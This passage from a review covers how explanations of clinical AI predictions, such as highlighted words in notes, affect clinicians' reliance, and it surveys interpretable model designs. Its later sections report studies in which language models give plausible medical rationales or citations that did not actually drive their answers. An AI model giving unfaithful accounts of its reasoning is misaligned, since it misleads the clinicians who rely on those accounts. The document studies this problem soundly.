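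If the model is right half the time, the same habits add 7.5 right decisions and 15 wrong ones. At these rates, highlights raise accuracy only when the model is right more than two-thirds of the time, and mortality alarms are usually right much less often than that. In the earlier example, where 69% of alarms were false, clinicians with these habits would judge 63% of alarms correctly without highlights and 47% with them.

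Clinicians' agreement with a model can't show whether an explanation helped them. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) found that three experienced doctors agreed with diagnoses more often after a language model explained how the patient's complaints supported them. Between 5% and 30% of the language model's outputs contained potential errors, so some of the extra agreement may have been mistaken.

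Follow rates also include clinicians who had already reached the same answer without the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoid this by recording each physician's answer before showing the advice and counting only the cases in which the advice could change whether the answer is correct. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that physicians correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

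### Scoring a changed probability

A mortality model gives a probability, so there is often no right or wrong advice to follow. An estimate of 30% isn't wrong just because the patient survives, and a doctor can move part of the way towards it. Weight of advice measures how far the doctor moves:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

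A doctor who first estimates 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor kept the first estimate, and 1 means the doctor adopted the model's estimate.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues measured whether clinicians relied appropriately on a model when estimating the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They call reliance appropriate if clinicians rely on the model when its estimate is better than their own, and don't when it is worse. The researchers could judge which estimate was better because they had a reference age for each fetus. A patient's risk of death has no such reference value. The record shows only whether the patient died, and an estimate of 60% may have been a good one even if the patient survived.

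Researchers can still score risk estimates over many patients. The Brier score is the average squared distance between each estimate $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a death and 0 for survival:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. If a patient's true risk is $r$ and a doctor states $p$, the expected penalty works out as

$$r(1-p)^2 + (1-r)\,p^2 = (p - r)^2 + r(1 - r)$$

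The last term is chance, which no doctor can remove. The rest is smallest when the doctor states the true risk, so overstating or understating it makes the total larger on average.

Accuracy at a threshold may not reflect large changes in an estimate. Suppose 30% of a group of patients die, and three doctors each assign a single risk of death to everyone in the group. An estimate above 50% counts as a predicted death.

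| Estimate for every patient | Accuracy at a 50% threshold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 45% | 70% | 0.23 |

All three have the same accuracy because none of them predicts any deaths. A highlight that moved a doctor's estimate from 10% to 30% would improve it, and one that moved it from 30% to 45% would make it worse, but only the Brier score would reflect either change.

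The Brier score needs a reference point too. If 10% of patients die, a doctor who predicts a 10% risk for everyone scores 0.09, which looks excellent even though the predictions don't distinguish the patients who die from those who survive. The AUROC of those predictions would be 0.5, the same as chance. An experiment should therefore report both measures for estimates made before and after doctors see the explanation, along with the weight of advice.

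Studies can also address the hidden risk by using hypothetical patients. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* gave clinicians three cases of advanced lung cancer and compared their estimates with a prognosis drawn from published research. The clinicians estimated the prognosis and made decisions about palliative care and advance care planning, first from the case alone and then with an estimate from an imaginary machine learning model. The model's estimate had no explanation, so the study can't show what highlights would add, but its design could easily include them.

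### The missing experiment

A brief search of arXiv and PubMed found no experiment in which clinicians made decisions with and without a mortality model's highlights in clinical notes, although one may exist. Hou and Wang used this kind of model and display, but they surveyed preferences rather than testing decisions. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP) (2025)* adds written explanations to a model that predicts death from heart failure, and its evaluation consists of three clinicians' ratings and comments on ten synthetic patients.

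In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents (2026)*, three intensive care clinicians assessed 72 selected cases before seeing an AI agent's work-up, and the study plots their predictions of death within 30 and 90 days as ranges. This is close to the first half of an experiment on whether highlights help clinicians judge when to rely on a prediction. The second half would collect the same clinicians' estimates with and without highlights.

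In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors chose the next hour's dose of fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor worked under four conditions: with the patient's data alone, with added information from other doctors, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the features that had influenced it. The setting is relevant, but the explanations covered a table of measurements instead of notes, and the model recommended a dose instead of estimating a risk.

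The best evidence on highlighted text comes from outside medicine, and the best evidence on clinicians comes mostly from images.

### Highlighted words in reviews

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, the workers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mainly positive or negative. A BERT-family transformer gave a recommendation with its confidence, and in some versions LIME highlighted the words behind the recommendation. The researchers chose reviews on which the model was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The third task used law school admission questions with written explanations. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task.

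With the model's help, people's accuracy on the beer reviews rose from 82% to 89%, which was also higher than the model's accuracy alone. With highlights, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different from showing only the model's confidence. Highlighting the words for the predicted class tended to make people more accurate when the recommendation was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews when it was wrong. Written explanations also made people less accurate on the law questions when the recommendation was wrong.

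The book reviews were an exception, with highlights raising people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the model's mistakes obvious and learnt to rely on it less. A wrong mortality estimate is rarely obvious when it appears. The workers were also told after every review whether they had been right, whereas a doctor may wait days for the outcome, and by then the treatment may have changed it.

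In one version, the explanations were phrases that a researcher had picked by hand for being short and convincing, and the workers did no better with them than with LIME's. This suggests that making the highlights look more sensible is unlikely to be enough. Faithful highlights might still help, since a convincing phrase need not reflect what drove the model's prediction.

Bansal and colleagues also explain why earlier studies had seemed more favourable. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, with words highlighted to help them. They were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. When the model is more accurate than people, simply following it more often can raise their accuracy, as in the worked example. In all eight earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulate, people with help did worse than the model alone.

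### Clinicians given wrong advice

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. According to *The Hospitalist*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine short cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of these participants, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

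*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over a baseline without AI when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% with a systematically biased model, and the explanations did not reduce the harm. The 4.4% gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

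The participants had to choose a diagnosis, not estimate a risk of death. The study is still important for mortality highlights because one of their main purposes is to expose bad reasons for a prediction. A highlight on "family meeting" can help a doctor reject an estimate only if the doctor recognises the problem and acts on it.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared types of explanation by asking 85 doctors and medical students to judge suggested findings in 80 chest X-rays each. Twenty suggestions came without an explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Participants believed each version came from a different AI model, but the same classifier made all the suggestions and was right 70% of the time.

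Accuracy over all cases did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the suggestion was wrong, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. Participants preferred the written explanations and ranked heatmaps last. On average, they thought the heatmap model was 17% less accurate than the one that wrote explanations.

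Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is different from whether it was faithful. Explanations helped when a good one came with a correct suggestion or a poor one came with a wrong suggestion. In those cases, people who saw both types of explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw none. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, a heatmap lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary software, which marks punctuation whenever its prediction is wrong, would help its users for the same reason.

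Mortality highlights may not give that kind of warning. A patient with septic shock can survive even though the model estimated a high risk of death and highlighted passages that any doctor would accept as reasons for it. Heatmaps are the closest thing to highlights in this study, but it is harder to tell what the model responded to from a marked area of an X-ray than from a highlighted word. The heatmap results may therefore understate how persuasive highlights are.

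### Persuasive explanations in skin diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) reports a larger comparison. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people used the AI's predictions.

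| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 3.9 points with written explanations and by 3.0 points with the AI's confidence alone. Results with the heatmap differed by less than one point from those with the confidence alone.

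In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and the AI's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 17.7 points when the AI gave written explanations and 25.8 when it gave only predictions, but the difference could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that expertise protected them.

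That conclusion needs some caution because physicians who were right about one case in nine had little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another does no worse on this measure. Better support comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. A larger share of them were right only when the AI was right.

Written explanations helped the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI. Clinicians estimating mortality could find it as useful to know how far to trust their own judgement as to have a better estimate. Physicians in this study had a photograph and no medical history, so they could not check the AI against other evidence as they could on a ward.

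### Citations that seem to support the answer

The study by Chanda and colleagues is closer to highlighting in one respect, because physicians read passages of text that appeared to support the AI's answer. The AI, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After answering, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

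The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance 64.6%, so they did not follow CORA blindly. But both figures depended heavily on what they thought of the citations.

| | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
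|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 93% of the time when at least two of them found a supporting citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. Relying more on supported answers was therefore sensible on average. The danger is that physicians are much less likely to reject a wrong answer when a passage seems to support it.

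Seeing supporting citations may not have caused all of this difference, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign them at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, even though they were told to judge the two separately. The groups that saw wrong advice were also small. The questions had one correct answer, and the cited passages came from the medical literature instead of the patient's record. A highlighted passage about the patient might seem more relevant than one from a textbook, but it can only show that the patient was ill, which the doctor usually already knows.

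### Studies in which explanations helped

Some experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. The clearest one for language models is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three types of output from GPT-4. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

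Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard output. Some of the 7.2 points may therefore come from more accurate diagnoses. A post hoc highlight can't have this benefit because it leaves the prediction unchanged. To isolate the effect of highlights, an experiment should use identical predictions with and without them.

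*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy (2024)* reports that dermatologists were significantly more accurate when they saw explanations as well as predictions than when they saw predictions alone. In the part of the study that used dedicated eye-tracking equipment, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both diagnoses, rose from 84.0% to 86.3%. More experienced dermatologists gained as much as others.

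Other gains have been too small to distinguish from chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, so almost all of the improvement came from the predictions.

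The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues had a similar result. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 images at each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with explanations, which showed parts of earlier images that resembled the new one. Neither the improvement with explanations nor the rise in appropriate reliance, from 65.8% to 69.2%, was statistically significant.

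Individual clinicians reacted in opposite ways. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, whereas in the prescribing study, intensive care doctors' opinions of the explanations were unrelated to the effect on their decisions. Ten people are too few to settle that disagreement. A hospital that tests highlights should still look at each clinician's results, because an average change of zero could mean that half the staff improved and half got worse.

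### Ways to reduce overreliance

One remedy is to have clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly varying the order. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but seeing the AI's answer first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who received written explanations, seeing it first also raised, by 19 percentage points, the share classified as right only when the AI was right. This classification is rough because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide first, and their evidence supports this mainly as protection against bad advice.

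Having doctors estimate the risk before they see the model's output would suit a planned discussion about goals of care. The doctor could read the note, enter an estimate and then open the display. That first estimate could also be used to calculate weight of advice, which requires one. This order would work less well for alarms, because a doctor who receives one already knows that the model's estimate is high. Software could hide the exact figure until the doctor had entered one, but the doctor would still have reason to guess high.

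Another approach is to show evidence against the prediction. Bansal and colleagues designed an adaptive display that highlighted words for the predicted class when the model was confident and words for both classes when it was not. They set the threshold at the model's median confidence, and the model made 7 of its 8 mistakes on each set of reviews in the less confident half. People agreed with the model less often in that half, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

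A mortality display that uses red and blue already highlights evidence for both outcomes, much like the two-class version. In a pilot study with beer reviews, that version led to less overreliance than highlighting evidence for only the predicted class. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two in the main experiment, so the reason to show both colours is more that they give a fuller account of the model than that they have been shown to improve decisions.

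The model's record on similar cases may be more useful than an explanation. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Showing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better.

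For mortality, such a display might report how many earlier patients with similar notes and a similar estimate had died. Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. Grouping together all patients with pneumonia could obscure the model's poor performance on those whose families had asked for a meeting. For patients with rare combinations of illnesses, there would also be very few similar cases to count.

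Readers can also check the evidence themselves if it is close at hand. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers judged an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open the documents behind each verdict. They rated the documents the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate.

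Highlights have one advantage over separate written explanations because they leave the evidence on the page, but this only helps if the clinician reads beyond the coloured words. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Clinicians under time pressure may read the uncoloured text no more often.

### Is reliance too narrow a measure?

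Even a well-run experiment on reliance may miss much of a mortality estimate's effect on care. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers too often judge clinical software by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the model's own task. Clinicians may use part of an output, or use it differently in an urgent case, and they rarely just accept or reject it. Weight of advice captures a partial change in a doctor's estimate, but it misses the effect on a doctor who keeps the same estimate and decides to check the patient again in an hour.

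The design of a test can also make the task unrealistic. In a pilot study, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit, and participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. To make people engage with the AI, the researchers then set a five-minute limit and had them choose between using its prediction and doing more research. Both versions measure something real, but they would give very different estimates of how much people rely on the AI.

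Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that a wrong diagnosis may lead a doctor to order a test or arrange a prompt follow-up that helps the patient. Explanations may have other benefits, such as helping staff talk to patients or justify a decision to colleagues. A study that records only the final answer would miss these benefits.

Mistakes of reliance still matter despite the objection, and Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon the measures. They want experiments to resemble clinical work and to follow what happens after the prediction. If a highlight helps staff explain an estimate to a family, it can do so just as effectively when the estimate is wrong. Counting how often clinicians follow wrong predictions gives equal weight to a false alarm that only brings a nurse to the bedside for ten minutes and one that leads a family to consider stopping treatment, which could result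 in the patient's death.

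## Other ways to explain a prediction made from notes

A model whose predictions are explained by highlighted words still processes the whole note, so unhighlighted text may also have affected the estimate. Some other designs restrict which text the model uses or how it combines the evidence. Others explain the prediction in sentences, usually written by a large language model, and link them to the record. Few studies of these designs involve predicting death from notes, and most concern diagnoses, exam questions or texts from outside medicine.

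### Predicting from selected passages alone

In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks out a few passages from the note. A separate classifier makes the prediction from those passages alone, and the clinician is shown the same passages.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues built such a system, FRESH, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020). They first trained an ordinary BERT model on whole texts and used its attention weights or gradients to score each word. They then kept a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score, and trained a new classifier on these extracts. The scores, including those from attention weights, don't have to be faithful, because they only determine which words the new classifier receives.

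Once the selector has chosen the passages, no other word in the note can affect the classifier's output. The design also avoids the main objection to removal tests, because the classifier is trained on extracts rather than complete notes. The loss of accuracy varied between tasks.

| Texts | Share kept | F1, whole text | F1, best extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Passages with questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
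| News items | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The trial abstracts are the closest to admission notes in length, at about 350 words, and the classifier saw only 35 of them.

The guarantee covers the classifier, but the selector still reads the whole note. Suppose a selector has learnt to pass on "family at bedside" when it finds "comfort measures only" elsewhere in the note, and "tolerating diet" when it doesn't. The classifier then learns to associate "family at bedside" with death. The display correctly shows everything the classifier read but omits "comfort measures only", the phrase that determined the selection. Deleting that phrase from the note could change which passage the selector picks, and so change the predicted risk. FRESH trains its parts separately, so the selector isn't rewarded for sending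 such signals, but this doesn't rule them out. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily say why the system selected a passage, or how the classifier uses it.

They also asked crowdworkers to classify film reviews from the extracts. The workers were right 92% of the time with unbroken passages and 87% with scattered words, but also 84% with random unbroken passages of the same length. The physician in the study by Feng and colleagues might therefore have done fairly well with random sentences too.

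*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to reports that investigators write at the scene of a death, to predict whether the death was an overdose. Its selector picks whole sentences that match a list of features from experts, such as injection equipment or an earlier overdose, so the matching feature gives at least a partial reason for each choice. The table shows the average F1 for overdoses and other deaths.

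| Classifier | Full report | Selected sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.811 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3 | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.831 |

Both classifiers did best when given the selected sentences together with the full report. A classifier can then use text that the selector left out, so its prediction is no longer guaranteed to depend only on the selected sentences.

The closest result for mortality comes from EviGen, the system whose explanations seven medical students rated. It uses discharge notes and diagnosis codes to predict death within a year. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.871, and 0.868 when the model predicted from only the five pieces of evidence with the highest integrated gradients. With five pieces chosen for their similarity to a list of known risk factors, the AUROC was 0.661. A language model that they fine-tuned on up to 32,000 tokens of each record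 reached 0.881, only slightly better than EviGen with the five highest-gradient pieces. Li and colleagues caution that discharge notes are short and full of relevant facts, which makes the right passages easier to find than in a long record.

### Weighing each piece of evidence

McInerney, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction*, used a language model to find the evidence and a much simpler formula to combine it. The language model goes through a patient's past reports with a list of questions, such as whether the patient shows signs of pneumonia. If it answers yes, a second prompt asks it to write the evidence as a short snippet. A smaller model, ClinicalBERT, gives each snippet a score $s_j$, and the formula averages the scores:

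$$P = \sigma\Big(b + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} s_j\Big)$$

$E$ is the number of snippets, $b$ is the log-odds of the condition among all patients, and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

The system predicted cancer, pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, but the same formula could predict death. In an invented example, 10% of patients die, so $b$ is −2.2, and the snippets are "intubated overnight" (+3), "acute kidney injury" (+1) and "follows commands" (−1). The average score is +1, which gives a risk of 23%. If the doctor knows that the patient was never intubated, the software can drop that snippet. The remaining scores average 0, and the risk returns to 10%. This requires no attribution method, because each snippet's contribution is part of the formula.

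Because the model averages the snippets' scores, a fourth snippet with a score of 0 would lower the risk from 23% to 19%, even though it provides no evidence about the outcome. McInerney and colleagues chose the average because it worked better than a sum when the number of snippets varied. They suspect that strong snippets may get inflated scores to offset the weak ones. By itself, "intubated overnight" would give a risk of 69%, and a reader could easily take that figure too literally.

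The formula also can't represent interactions between snippets. ClinicalBERT processes "no melena" as a unit, so a negation inside a snippet can still affect the prediction. But if one snippet reports bleeding and a later one reports that it has stopped, the second can't cancel the first. In the team's tests, the formula was no less accurate than black-box models given the same input. Using the language model's snippets instead of all the sentences in the record did reduce accuracy somewhat.

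A snippet may be false even though its score is exact. Clinicians reviewed 108 snippets, of which 42 were paraphrases. A later check found that 5 of these paraphrases were wholly or partly invented, though the clinicians had rated 3 of the 5 as useful. One such error described a bleeding lesion in the colon that the patient no longer had, according to the report.

To imitate a first look at an unfamiliar patient, four clinicians from the research team spent about three minutes on each record and estimated how likely each condition was. They then read the system's snippets one at a time. Across 24 patients, they rated 37.8% of the full system's snippets as useful or very useful. The figure was 24.2% when the language model's confidence determined the order, and 25.6% when the system showed sentences from the record instead of written snippets. With only about 55 snippets per version, differences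 of this size could be due to chance.

The clinicians changed an estimate in seven cases. In two, they raised the likelihood of a condition that later appeared in the record. In the other five, they changed the likelihood of a condition that the software had not found in later reports, mostly by raising it. The snippets might therefore help doctors miss fewer diagnoses but also lead them to suspect more conditions that the patient doesn't have.

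### Comparing the patient with a typical one

Doctors often compare a new patient with earlier ones, and a prototype model predicts in a similar way. In *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2022) built one called ProtoPatient, using the admission notes from their earlier benchmark. It predicts which of 1,266 diagnoses a patient will have at discharge.

For each diagnosis, attention weights pick out the relevant words in the note and combine them into a vector $v$. The model also learns a prototype vector $u$, which represents a typical patient with that diagnosis. The score depends only on the distance between the two:

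$$\hat{y} = \sigma(-\lVert v - u \rVert)$$

The doctor sees the highlighted words and the earlier patient whose vector is closest to the prototype. Because a distance can't be negative, the score is at most 0.5, and it falls to 0.12 at a distance of 2. The score can rank patients by risk, but it needs rescaling before it can be read as a percentage.

The model was more accurate than the ordinary transformers it was compared with. Its average AUROC across all diagnoses was 0.869, against 0.835 for PubMedBERT, and the largest gains were for rare diagnoses. Not all of the gain came from the prototypes, since PubMedBERT reached 0.847 when the team gave it the same kind of attention and equally short vectors.

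Two doctors tested the system on 20 patients. They found that the prototype patient showed typical signs of the main diagnosis in 21 of 23 cases, and that seeing this patient helped them decide in 17. They also judged the highlighted words for all 203 diagnoses that the model had predicted or missed.

| Model's prediction | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the diagnosis | 78 of 88 (89%) |
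| Predicted a diagnosis the patient did not have | 50 of 71 (70%) |
| Missed the diagnosis | 22 of 44 (50%) |

The highlights looked worse when the model was wrong, which could help a doctor notice an error. But 70% of the false alarms still came with mostly relevant highlights.

In a test on three diagnoses that masked the words each method highlighted, ProtoPatient's performance fell faster than PubMedBERT's did with LIME and other post hoc methods. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that ProtoPatient's highlights are more faithful. However, the test compared two different models, and a model that relies on fewer words will lose more performance when those words are masked. The earlier objections to attention weights also apply to ProtoPatient's highlights.

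The patient on the screen is also only the nearest match to the prototype, the list of 256 numbers that the prediction uses. The prototype doesn't belong to any real patient, and the patient shown may differ from it in ways that matter. Two patients could be close because both had sepsis or because the same department wrote both notes, and the doctor can't tell which from the distance.

ProtoPatient has one prototype per diagnosis, which its developers consider a limitation because a disease can look different in different patients. Mortality would be harder to represent this way, because a single prototype for death would have to cover septic shock, brain haemorrhage and advanced cancer. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) describes a survival model with several prototypes, which might place a patient between one who died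 early and one who lived moderately long. The paper recommends using real patients as prototypes so that doctors can read their records.

### Written explanations of a prediction

A free-text rationale can come from the model that made the prediction or from a second model that explains it afterwards, as GPT-4 did in the survey by Hou and Wang.

In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well such explanations match the model they describe. Their mortality model used measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care. A small language model, Llama 3.2, wrote an explanation from the same patient's data and the predicted risk. It received no attribution scores, so its account of what had mattered was a guess.

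The researchers compared the factors in each explanation with the three features that had the largest SHAP scores. They measured the match by intersection over union, so two lists of three that share one feature would score 0.2. The average over 14 patients was 0.171, and half of the explanations shared no feature with the SHAP list.

A more elaborate version worked in four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. It scored 0.762 for using guidelines, compared with 0.143 for the simple version, and was rated slightly more plausible. But its overlap with the SHAP features was only 0.077. The test covered fourteen patients and one small language model, so it isn't conclusive, though it shows how an explanation can become more medically sound while describing the model less accurately.

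When the same language model predicts and explains, the explanation could in principle match what led to the prediction. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this on 150 medical exam questions with six language models. Each model answered a question and listed up to five clinical concepts as reasons for its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a cause of the original answer.

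Only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then add a sensible medical explanation.

Part of the result may have a more benign explanation. Easy questions often contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one leaves the others, as when a note repeats a fact. Wrong answers may also be less stable, so that almost any edit changes them, and the score doesn't subtract answers that would have changed anyway. Consistent with this, models changed their answers less often on easy questions and on questions they answered the same way in repeated runs.

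It is also unclear what it means to remove a concept that the model inferred from other findings. In the study's worked example, a newborn has a cleft palate and a heart defect, and one of the cited concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that the model inferred from them. *TRIAGE* (2026), which predicts death in intensive care, uses a more careful procedure. For each sentence in a rationale, a language model lists all the patient data the sentence relies on, and a script erases that data. If the sentence describes a trend, the script erases the whole series of measurements. Nobody should be able to derive the sentence from the data that remains.

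### A true quotation that did not drive the prediction

A rationale that quotes the record is easier to check, because software can confirm with a text search that the quoted words are in the note. Deciding whether those words support the explanation takes some medical judgement, and finding out whether they affected the prediction takes an experiment on the model.

Suppose a model estimates a 60% risk of death, mostly because the note contains "hospice". The rationale instead quotes "BP 82/40 on two pressors", meaning dangerously low blood pressure despite two drugs to raise it. The quotation is accurate and would justify a high estimate, but deleting it from the note lowers the estimate only to 59%. A doctor who finds the quotation in the note may trust the estimate more, even though the quoted passage barely affected it.

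*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) draws this distinction for language models that cite documents. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the statement depended on the document. A model can give an answer it learned in training and then search for a passage that fits. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) notes that the developers of three search systems reported how good the answers were, but not how many citations were faithful.

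EviGen narrows the gap by selecting the evidence before a language model writes the explanation. Integrated gradients rank the passages by their effect on the prediction, and the language model has to quote from the top five. This also raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's mortality explanations in which all quotations and citations were correct, from 24.9% with the full record to 72.9% with EviGen's passages. The attribution score beside each quotation refers to the prediction model, but the sentence of reasoning that follows still comes from the language model.

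In *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) checked the accuracy of citations and their effect. Their system, Cedar, uses a language model to predict complications in children with diabetes, mostly from structured data, and lists the recorded values behind each prediction. Only 4 of the 70,246 cited values did not match the record.

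In a smaller set of cases, the team then masked the cited values. Masking the most important one changed the predicted probability by 0.11 on average, and masking the top ten changed it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for masking ten random values. The citations therefore mattered as a group, even though usually no single one was decisive. This is a reason to be careful with the 23.3% from the exam questions, where the researchers removed concepts only one at a time.

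Specialists usually failed to spot Cedar's mistakes from its citations and reasoning, even though the citations were accurate and influential. Two specialists read both for 63 cases, without the predicted probability or the rest of the record, and said which outcome the evidence supported. Cedar had been wrong in 31 of the cases. In 29 of those, at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion, and in 24 both did. Palacios and colleagues point out that doctors with the full record might have done better, which is a good reason not to show a rationale on its own.

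The wording of an explanation may help reveal some wrong predictions. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, studied a language model's explanations of how it had classified reviews, news and encyclopedia entries. When a prediction was wrong, the explanation contained more words that a separate, simpler classifier treated as evidence against that prediction. This doesn't show which words the language model had used, but software could warn the reader when an explanation cites evidence against the prediction.

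### Summaries linked to the record

A summary of the record describes the patient's condition but doesn't explain the model's prediction. It can still help a doctor judge the prediction if the doctor can check the summary quickly. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tests a display in which clicking a summary sentence opens the original note at the matching sentence. Forty-six clinicians and medical students tried it on invented patients and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The study did not measure whether they caught more errors.

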